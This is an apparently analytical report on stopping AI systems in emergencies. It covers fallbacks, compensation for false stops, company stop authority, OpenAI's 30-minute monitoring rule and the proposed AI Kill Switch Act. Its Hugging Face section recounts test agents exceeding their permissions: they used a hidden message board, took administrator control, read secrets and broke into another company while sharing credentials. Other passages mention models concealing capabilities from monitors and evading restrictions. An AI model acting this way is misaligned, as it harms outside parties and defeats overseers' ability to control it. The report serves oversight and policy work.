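A narrow stop works only if the developer knows where the danger is. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping a list of trusted customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. But in one of their scenarios, a fictional developer decides against this because attackers could break into the trusted accounts and continue from there. Starting with a narrow stop can also prolong the harm. If the developer tries four progressively wider stops and spends an hour on each, the harm continues for four hours. For a fast-moving danger, it is better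 to start with a wide stop and narrow it as the facts become clear.

The idea has since moved from proposals into products and draft law. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the list and adds that the approach needs continuous logging and thresholds that the developer sets in advance. Fable 5 diverted risky requests to an older model, which was a restriction by capability. According to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government*, Anthropic said this affected under 5 percent of sessions, while an outside test found rerouting in 8 percent of its tasks, mostly on scientific questions.

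The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to be able to suspend single accounts, cut off users, stop inference and shut a system down. It includes gentler measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, only in a list that the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider when writing the rules. The resulting rule could therefore require developers to be able to suspend accounts and shut down whole systems, but require few measures in between.

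### Fallbacks

A fallback saves the most money when many people depend on the system, because they can keep working even during a full shutdown. An older model from the same developer is usually the easiest fallback to arrange, because it accepts the same kind of request and can run on the machines that ran the halted model.

AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that during the June 2026 withdrawal, new sessions in Anthropic's own products opened on another Claude model, but requests that customers' software sent to Fable 5 failed. People using Anthropic's products could carry on with a slightly weaker assistant, while companies needed a programmer to switch their software to a different model. Customers can avoid that work by setting up their software in advance to try a second model whenever a request to the first fails.

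O'Brien and colleagues note that an older model that handles only shorter documents will reject long requests. Instructions tuned for the new model may also produce worse results on the old one, and the old one may have the same fault as the new one. In another of their scenarios, a model secretly takes computing power from other users' sessions, and the developer doesn't offer any earlier model until it has checked whether the earlier ones do this too.

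A fallback from the same developer also leaves customers exposed to that developer's outages. *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (IsAIDownNow, 2026) reports that errors affected Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at the same time for 1 hour 18 minutes. A customer whose fallback was a smaller Claude model would have lost both the main model and the fallback.

A second developer's model gives more independence, but the September outage showed how competitors can depend on each other. The outage began around the time that a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, which ran Grok, failed. SpaceX apologised to other companies that rent computing power from it. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, although nobody has confirmed that this is why Claude failed. Some users guessed that people leaving Claude and Grok had then overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. Ticong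 (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models does little good when several fail together.

Overload is a risk even if it was not the cause that day. Suppose one service has half the market, and a competitor with a quarter of the market runs at 70 percent of its capacity. If half of the first service's users switch to the competitor, its load doubles to 140 percent of capacity, and it fails too. An essential customer therefore needs reserved capacity with a second developer, which costs money every month whether or not anyone orders a stop.

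Simple software or people are the most independent fallback. The dental clinics could send callers to a web page with fixed appointment slots, and receptionists could handle emergencies by phone. This fallback is slower, but it works whatever has gone wrong with the AI. It quickly becomes unreliable if nobody uses it, because receptionists leave and their replacements never learn to run the calendar by hand.

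### Saved work and notice

An agent loses less work when it is stopped if its program saves the state of the job at regular intervals. Stopping an eight-hour job at a random moment loses four hours of work on average, or seven and a half minutes if the program saves every 15 minutes. The saved state should include the agent's instructions and notes as well as its results, or the agent will have to work out again what it was doing.

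A saved state can preserve the fault. If an attacker slipped a false instruction into the agent's notes, restoring the notes brings back that instruction too. Operators should therefore keep several older versions and check the one they restore. The AI Kill Switch Act's preservation requirements for developers would not cover customers' unfinished work.

Warning the people who depend on a system gives them time to finish urgent jobs and switch to a fallback, but the danger continues in the meantime. If a real fault would do $10 million of harm an hour and there is a 10 percent chance that the alarm is real, an hour's notice costs $1 million in expected harm. The notice is worth giving if it saves customers more than that. It makes little sense when a criminal would use the hour to finish an attack.

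O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers sort their customers in advance and contact the safety-critical ones first. An email and a public announcement are enough for ordinary subscribers. A hospital should have a direct line, and preferably an automatic signal that its software can act on before anyone reads a message. The Kill Switch Act would require a developer to tell users, where practicable, about an order and how it might affect them, but only after the government has issued it.

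### Limiting dependence

All of these measures become harder once an essential service has built its work around one system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that little depended on either system by then, and they worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on.

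Dependence on an AI system also creates opposition to shutting it down. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anything a shutdown would damage is valuable to somebody, who therefore has a reason to resist the shutdown. It also predicts that people's emotional attachment to AI systems will add perhaps as much pressure as economic dependence. Switching off a popular companion chatbot may anger more users than switching off an accounting tool, even though the accounting tool does more economically important work.

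A vendor's market share is a poor measure of how many essential services depend on it. CrowdStrike had about 15 percent of the market for security software in 2023, yet its faulty update affected every airline in the Fortune 500 and roughly three-quarters of the leading banks and healthcare organisations, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). To know what a stop would endanger, a developer or regulator needs a list of essential customers and what they use the model for. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure, which they could only guess at without such a list.

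An ambulance service shows why a limit may be necessary. Suppose its call centre handles 100 calls an hour with an AI system, and the staff who remain could handle 40 without it. After a three-hour stop, 180 callers would be waiting. A rule could require the service to show that it can handle every life-threatening call without the system for, say, 24 hours. The service might comply by keeping more staff or by training people from other departments.

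Similar rules require hospitals to have backup power, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to have exit plans for outside technology services that support their critical functions. But an exit plan may allow months for an orderly move, which is far too slow for an emergency stop.

Limiting dependence on an AI system can make a service worse or more expensive. If the system reads scans more accurately than a hospital's doctors, some patients will get a worse reading when doctors read scans alone to stay in practice. Running two systems side by side avoids this but costs more. The limits are easiest to defend where an interruption could kill people within hours. In a few cases it is better not to use AI at all. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a decision to launch nuclear weapons, where relying on a fallback could be riskier than never involving AI.

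### Who should pay for a false stop

Even with good fallbacks, some false stops will be expensive, and the rule on who pays will affect how readily people order stops. In the invented case, a stop costs the developer $15 million. The developer's share of the harm would be $100 million, and a stop prevents $80 million of that. The right threshold for society is 6.25 percent. The table shows the developer's own threshold under different rules for false alarms.

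| Rule when the alarm proves false | Developer's threshold |
|---|---|
| Nobody pays anyone | 19% |
| Developer pays customers $30 million for their interrupted work | 41% |
| A fund pays customers $30 million | 19% |
| A fund pays the developer $10.7 million | 6.25% |
| A fund pays the developer its full $15 million | 0% |

Making the developer compensate customers seems fair, but it more than doubles the evidence the developer wants before it stops. Paying the developer in full goes too far in the other direction. A false stop would then cost it nothing, so it would stop on the faintest alarm and leave its customers to bear the disruption. Partial payment works best in this example. (Personal consequences for whoever gives the order can outweigh all of these sums.)

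If nobody compensates customers for a shutdown, they bear most of the loss and will favour developers who promise never to interrupt them. Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* reports that after the June withdrawal, Anthropic offered partial refunds to customers who had recently upgraded and then cancelled. A refund returns the subscription fee but not the value of the lost work. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* says businesses in Europe and Asia had no recourse, and passes on advice to include a second model in future contracts.

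Contracts can add to the cost of a stop. If a developer has promised 99.9 percent uptime, a safety stop may put it in breach, and the penalty will give it a reason to restart too soon. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for emergencies. The exception needs narrow wording, or the developer will be tempted to describe ordinary breakdowns as safety stops.

Governments have faced a similar problem with animal diseases. A farmer who reports suspected bird flu may lose the whole flock, including birds that never caught it. Britain pays for healthy birds that officials cull, but not for those that are already sick or dead. Farmers therefore do better if they report early, while most of the flock is healthy. In 2022 the government began settling what it owed at the start of a planned cull instead of the end, so that farmers no longer lost money while they waited.

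An equivalent scheme for AI would pay developers that report a fault promptly and stop, and would pay them less if they delayed or had ignored earlier warnings. The fund would probably have to pay fixed amounts, because an interrupted week of research, unlike a hen, has no market price. Taxpayers may also object to compensating some of the richest companies in the world, which is a reason to pay customers first.

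Someone also has to decide which stops were false alarms. A stop that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm because there may be no harm to point to. An independent reviewer should therefore examine the fault that prompted the stop, and should not treat the absence of harm as proof that the alarm was false.

A government that orders a stop bears little of the cost, so it may act on weak evidence. The Kill Switch Act does not provide for compensation. Requiring the government to pay for orders that prove unfounded would encourage it to check the evidence and choose narrow measures, but an official who fears a $50 million bill may hesitate in a real emergency. Paying from general funds rather than the agency's own budget would reduce that fear but also weaken the incentive to be careful. Some payment still seems better than none, particularly to customers, who had no part in the decision.

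Insurance could spread the cost without involving the government, but existing policies would cover little of it. Insurers expected to pay only a small part of the CrowdStrike losses because companies had agreed to bear large amounts themselves and had bought policies with low limits. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* explains that policies also typically impose a waiting period before they cover an interruption at a supplier. A stop of a few hours could therefore end before the cover begins. We found no published policy written specifically for false stops of AI systems. An insurer that offered one could require a tested fallback in return for a lower premium, which would reduce the cost of a stop as well as spreading it.

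O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers pool their losses, as shipowners do in mutual insurers known as protection and indemnity clubs. Members would pay in regularly, and the pool would cover part of the losses of any member that had to withdraw a model. It would need rules against free riders, such as a developer that releases models carelessly and expects the others to pay. A harder problem is that the pool would be small. Thousands of ships can share the cost of one wreck, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, and a fault common to all those models could make every member claim at once.

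## Who inside a company may stop a system, and when

Compensation and insurance can protect a company from the cost of stopping a system, but a person still has to give the order. That person may doubt the alarm, assume that someone else should decide, or fear for their job. Three accidents not involving advanced AI show how this happens.

### Why people leave a working switch alone

In the escalator accident near Boston mentioned earlier, Steven McCluskey fell at Davis station shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, and nobody pressed the stop button until a transit employee did at 5:21. According to press reports that Perez cites, two riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Perez also cites a study of public conflicts caught on camera, in which at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. Some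 of the riders at Davis may have been willing to help but never thought of the button.

The transit authority later began using station screens to show riders where the buttons are, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. On 31 July a woman's clothing caught in an escalator at the same station, and a fellow rider pressed the button, as Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports. She escaped with a hand injury. The screens may have helped, but so may the publicity about McCluskey's death. The rider who pressed the button was also directly ahead of her, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026).

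On 6 July 1988, an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, shared a pipeline system with Piper and kept pumping oil, which helped feed the fire. Lord Cullen's 1990 public inquiry report describes how Claymore's manager continued production for about an hour while he sought more information, although a colleague urged him to stop. Shutting down would have been expensive, and the emergency was on another platform. Cullen found the managers of both platforms ill prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. The disaster killed 167 people, but burst gas pipelines also fed the fire, so it is hard to say how many of them an earlier stop would have saved.

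On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, began sending out millions of unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the company, it made four million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Staff reacted quickly, but they tried to repair the software while it kept trading instead of stopping it, and one attempted fix made the losses worse. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. The system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they were not designed as alarms and staff did not usually read them. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

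Fear of blame also discourages people from ordering a stop, because a false stop is easy to trace to one person, while responsibility for a missed stop is often shared. Suppose a manager thinks she has a 20 percent chance of losing her job if she orders a stop and the alarm is false, but only a 10 percent chance if she does nothing and the alarm is true, since several colleagues will have missed it too. If she considers only her job, she will wait until the alarm is at least two-thirds likely to be true. The company's threshold, which depends on the cost of the stop and the harm it prevents, might be a few percent.

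### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and on Hugging Face's account.

| Date | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
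| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to a test of hacking skills, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| Sunday 5 July | After an outage, responders find that somebody has taken administrator control of an internal service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
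| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and stopped an intrusion of unknown origin |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| Sunday 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alarm |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test from running |
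| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down work with the main model's whole family, then all training and inference with the main model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from the same family still running and shuts it down |

The alarm on 27 June was genuine, and responders correctly identified its source. They may have found the explanation reassuring, since hacking is expected in a hacking test. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks after the alarm. Responders had taken strong action on 5 July, but the leaders of the response did not understand why the agents' communication, which another team had noticed in May, mattered. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed.

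On 19 July, the first stops came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Responders did not find the connection to Hugging Face until the next day, when they recovered stolen credentials and Hugging Face recognised two of them. The companies had already been in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was then asking as a possible victim.

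METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides an outside check on part of this account. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They confirmed the scale of the attack and found that it peaked on 11 July. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the attack may have faded partly because of this. OpenAI's response was outside the scope of the investigation, so the company is the only source for when it noticed and stopped the agents.

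Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. Its technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should" have. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

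### Choosing who decides

A company has to decide how many people must agree to a stop. Suppose each of two officers would answer the phone and order a justified stop 70 percent of the time, and would wrongly order a stop in 5 percent of false alarms. If either can act alone, they make 91 percent of justified stops and stop the system in almost 10 percent of false alarms. If both must agree, the figures fall to 49 percent and 0.25 percent. In practice the difference would be smaller, because the officers would see the same evidence and talk to each other. These figures support using the same rule as for signing keys, where one officer can order a narrow stop but a full shutdown takes two, unless the second can't be reached.

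The officer could be an engineer on duty or an executive. The engineer is awake, has the evidence on screen and knows what the switch does. All three alarms at OpenAI came at weekends, when an executive is harder to find. But an engineer may not know which customers depend on the system, and will hesitate to interrupt a business worth billions. An executive has the authority to accept that loss, but is often also responsible for the revenue. It is sensible to let the duty officer order narrow stops alone, and to bring in an executive for a full shutdown. The events of 27 June show that a duty officer also needs to know what other teams have seen.

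Automatic stops are much faster than human ones. At Knight, a control that enforced the $2 million limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a narrow automatic stop in which a monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can end a conversation that looks dangerous. The guide warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. A mistake is tolerable when it ends one user's conversation, but an automatic full shutdown could cut off millions of people because of a software error or an attacker who had learned how to trigger it.

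Software can also raise the alarm and leave the decision to people. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring first detected the July intrusion, which had spread through several of the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face then improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The rule also has to cover cases in which nobody can decide in time. As with a lease that cannot be renewed, tests and other work that can wait should stop, while a hospital's system may have to keep running with fewer permissions until its fallback takes over.

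| Choice | Narrow stop | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| How many people | One | Two, or one for a limited time |
| Who | Duty officer | Duty officer and an executive |
| Human or automatic | Automatic where harm spreads fast | Human, with automatic alarms |
| If nobody decides | Stop | Make a narrower stop and keep calling |

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI made stopping the default response to its most serious alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes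 that the alarm is false.

The rule applies mainly to OpenAI's own research. Monitoring is required when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the inference it covers. The company has not said how much of its computing that is, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

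The rule's main advantage is that a responder who is unsure has to stop the system. In June, the default when unsure was to carry on. Pausing the test half an hour after the alarm on 19 July would have stopped it at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

But 30 minutes can also be too long. On 11 July, the agents shared working credentials with one another only 26 minutes after they first accessed confidential data on Hugging Face's servers. The 30 minutes also start only when the page goes out, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity. A pause could therefore come an hour after detection, even if everyone follows the rule.

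What counts as a false alarm is also unclear. The responders on 27 June could equally well have called the alarm false, because the activity came from an authorised test, or true, because the agents were doing things the test did not allow. Under the first interpretation, the new rule would have changed nothing. OpenAI should state that an innocent explanation for an agent's misbehaviour does not make the alarm false.

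OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company had improved its detection of these kinds of behaviour after the incident. A monitor should do well on an incident its designers have just studied, and the next one may look different.

#### How many false alarms?

Neither of OpenAI's August posts gives a false-alarm rate, so this example of the workload uses assumed numbers. Suppose the monitors watch 100,000 agent runs a day, ten of which are dangerous. They catch eight of the ten and wrongly raise a top-level alarm for one in every 1,000 harmless runs. Responders would then receive about 108 alarms a day, about 100 of them false. If one person from each of the three teams spends half an hour on each false alarm, that takes 150 hours of work a day, or the full working day of about 19 people.

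If responders don't clear one in five false alarms in time, they will make 20 unnecessary pauses a day. Pausing one agent for two hours would hardly matter, but if every pause halts a test with 1,000 agents for that long, the company loses 40,000 agent-hours a day, and researchers will soon press for a higher alarm threshold. Each pause should therefore cover as few agents as the evidence allows, unless the agents are communicating, as they were in July.

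Reducing the error rate to one in 10,000 would leave ten false alarms and two unnecessary pauses a day, which a company could easily tolerate. Checking in several automated stages, as OpenAI does, should help because most suspicions never reach a person. But a stricter filter could also discard some real dangers.

It may be difficult to clear an alarm conclusively in half an hour. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine after the July attack. AI tools cut the work from days to hours, which would still have been too slow for OpenAI's deadline. Hugging Face also lost time because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the analysis. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Responders with a 30-minute limit need to arrange access to a model they can use for this work in advance.

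The rule works only if someone answers the page. OpenAI is building software to end a test automatically if nobody responds within a short time, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. It is also building tools to halt tests across the whole company by type of work or agent. Until these tools are ready, responders may decide within 30 minutes to stop but need longer to find everything they have to stop.

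### What companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both showed in 2026 that they would interrupt valuable work for safety reasons, but most of that work was research and training.

| Company | What it paused or stopped | When | Effect on existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Lost access, after a government order |
| OpenAI | Frontier models in research that could run code or use tools with internet access | From July | None reported |
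| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced in August | None reported |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced in August | None reported |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | September | Unclear, but the press reported a pause in training |
| OpenAI | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | None, since they had never had it |

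OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The company says its new security measures caused great cost and delay to its research, but gives no figures. Anthropic described its own pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause followed new incidents in which agents got around their restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

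Neither company is known to have voluntarily withdrawn a model from all its customers for safety reasons in 2026, but this doesn't prove that they would refuse to. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale after taking part in the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI had an argument for keeping it available. The agents in the test ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the instructions and software in its products can make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. That estimate is OpenAI's own and was partly based on preliminary work. Customers would have more reason to trust it if an outside evaluator had repeated the experiments.

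Written policies give limited guidance. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports concerns that OpenAI's models may have reached a level of risk at which the company's policy called for a temporary pause in development. Perez finds that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a running model.

In February 2026, before any of this happened, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks, and removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this is that if a careful company stops alone, customers and researchers may move to a less careful one, and the world may be no safer. But if every company adopts the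 same condition, no company will pause when none has a significant lead.

### Losing ground to rivals

Fear of rivals matters when a pause would be worthwhile if everybody paused but not if one company paused alone. A company will pause alone only if the benefit to it exceeds the combined cost of the delay and of losing ground to competitors. It will join a general pause if the benefit exceeds the cost of the delay. In a hypothetical case, a two-week pause reduces a company's expected losses from accidents by $200 million, but costs it $100 million in delay and, if its rivals don't pause, another $300 million in lost ground. The company would lose $200 million by pausing alone and gain $100 million by pausing with its rivals.

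Each company would still be tempted to promise a pause and secretly carry on, so the others need a way to check. Perez describes two proposals from 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies publicly asked for an international way to control the pace of automated AI development. Two months later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested placing outside evaluators inside companies and agreeing on checkpoints for new capabilities. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea the same day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to the evaluators.

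Outside evaluators could make an agreement to pause training more credible, because they would see whether training had stopped. But the agreement would need to include every company capable of catching up, and Perez's list of endorsers includes neither Meta nor any Chinese developer. An agreement among competitors to hold back products may also raise problems under competition law unless a government permits it.

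As Perez points out, these proposals address the pace of development but not how to stop a system already in use. Coordination matters less when stopping a deployed system. If one company's booking agent is cancelling appointments, its rivals have no reason to switch off theirs. The company may lose some customers, but a short stop with a good fallback should keep that loss small. The August pauses also suggest that competition does not prevent every unilateral stop. Both companies paused parts of their training despite fierce competition, though only for weeks and after embarrassing incidents.

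A coordinated stop would help when several companies' models share a dangerous fault, because an attacker blocked by one developer could otherwise move to another within minutes. The companies could agree beforehand to warn one another and block the same use, which would disrupt users far less than withdrawing all their models.

### A model authority rule

A company could adopt the following rule for any system whose failure might harm people outside the company. The times in it are starting points and should be shorter where harm spreads quickly.

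1. **Named role.** A duty officer, with a named deputy, is available at all hours and may order any narrow stop alone. A full shutdown also needs a named executive. If the executive does not answer within 15 minutes, the duty officer may order a full shutdown for one hour, and the deputy or another executive may extend it.
2. **Trigger.** The duty officer must consider a stop when a monitor raises a top-level alarm, when an employee or outsider reports serious harm, or when an agent acts outside its permissions. An authorised test is not an excuse for unauthorised behaviour.
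3. **Time limit.** Unless the duty officer can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the activity stops, as narrowly as the evidence allows. Essential services switch to their fallback first if an abrupt stop would be more dangerous. If nobody answers the alarm within ten minutes, software makes the narrow stop.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Nobody loses their job, pay or promotion for ordering a stop in good faith, even if the alarm proves false. The same protection covers anyone who reports a danger or refuses to restart a system they believe is unsafe.
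5. **Review.** Someone who is not responsible for the system's revenue must approve the restart in writing. Within a week, a reviewer from outside the team examines the stop, and every month the reviewer also checks a sample of alarms that staff dismissed. The board receives both sets of findings.

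## Giving a government the power to order a stop

A company's rule about who can order a shutdown is no help if the executives ignore it, or if the dangerous copies run on another company's machines. A government can give orders to every company involved, and it loses no sales when a system stops. But in June 2026 the US government had no law written for such an emergency, so it used export controls. Legislators in Washington and London have proposed laws that would cover these emergencies.

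### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The clauses described here come from a 13 July draft on a House website. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports the same main thresholds, deadlines and penalties for the bill as introduced. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks.

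The bill would apply to a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, at American cloud prices, and offers it to others through an online service. The company, together with its affiliates, must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. Anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

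These tests apply to whoever operates a system, not whoever trained it. They could cover a cloud company that rents out an open-weight model, even if the model's developer earns nothing. They would not cover a bank that runs a copy for its own staff, and they would cover new companies only after a delay. A developer that released its first model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year would not meet the revenue test until January 2028. The Secretary must update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, so these updates could close some of the gaps.

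Also within 90 days, the Secretary must require covered companies to maintain the four capabilities described earlier, which range from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The account requirement is surprisingly broad because it covers any user whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law, or even just the company's terms of service. Companies must be able to suspend these users, although the bill does not let the Secretary order them to do so in ordinary circumstances.

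The gentler measures discussed earlier remain optional. The government's voluntary shutdown standards are due 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule, so companies may have to start building the controls before they see the standards.

#### The emergency order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

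- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

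None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing".

The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It must do this "as soon as practicable", and the bill sets no fixed deadline for the stop itself. The department must verify the company's confirmation through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic check. This verification requirement is one of the bill's best features, because a company that has overlooked a copy will report in good faith that everything is off.

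A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is denied. The company may also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it. Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. The Attorney General can also take the company to court.

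#### Where the bill stands

In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses and someone will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects might then be better, because House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November and will control the chamber from January.

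Congress is also debating how much states should be allowed to regulate AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a broader bipartisan bill on overseeing advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that keeps stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

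### Would it have worked in July?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The breach may explain the timing, but it can't explain the bill's contents, because the draft is dated three days before Hugging Face announced an intrusion and a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

It is doubtful that the bill would have applied to the breach. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the attack began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of a structured test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could agree with either side.

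The fact that the model is unreleased is a smaller obstacle. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, but the draft is less clear. It covers a company only if the company offers covered technology to others, but it defines that technology only by the cost of the computing. OpenAI sells other models that presumably meet that definition, so its unreleased model might be covered too.

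Even if a court had agreed with the government that the agents' escape was a loss of control, the order would have come too late, because a company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

| When OpenAI "became aware" | Report due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Late May, when a team saw forbidden internet access | Mid-June | Nothing yet at Hugging Face |
| 27 June, when a monitor raised the first alarm | 12 July | The attack had peaked the day before |
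| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion | 4 August | The attack had been over for three weeks |

Only the first date gives the government time to act, but those events took place inside tests, where the exclusion is hardest to dispute. The Secretary could act without waiting for the company's report, but in early July no outsider knew there was anything to ask about.

The bill might have helped with the clean-up. OpenAI missed one version until 29 July, and a government inspector checking its shutdown against a list of versions might have found it sooner.

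#### Other weaknesses in the text

The requirement that an incident "has occurred" would cause trouble well beyond July. Suppose a developer learns that its public model will give working instructions for a pathogen, but no one is known to have used them. The Secretary would probably have to wait, because nobody has died, the model has concealed nothing, and it is pursuing no goal of its own. The bill mentions "credible risk" only in the list of things to consider when writing the rules for companies, not in the power to give orders.

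But the definition is too broad for small faults. When the dental clinics' booking agent cancels appointments without being asked, it is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. If a large company operates the model behind the agent, a Secretary looking for a reason to act against that company could call this a loss of control. The order would still have to be proportionate, so a court might strike down a full shutdown over cancelled appointments, but the ruling would probably take weeks.

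Another clause could excuse a company whose shutdown controls fail. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, and the clause makes no exception for emergency orders. A company that tried to obey an order and found that its controls did not work could claim 30 days to repair them. The bill would require companies to maintain the controls but does not require anyone to test them before an emergency, so a defect could easily go unnoticed until then. Congress could fix both problems by requiring regular tests and allowing the 30 days only for defects found in those tests.

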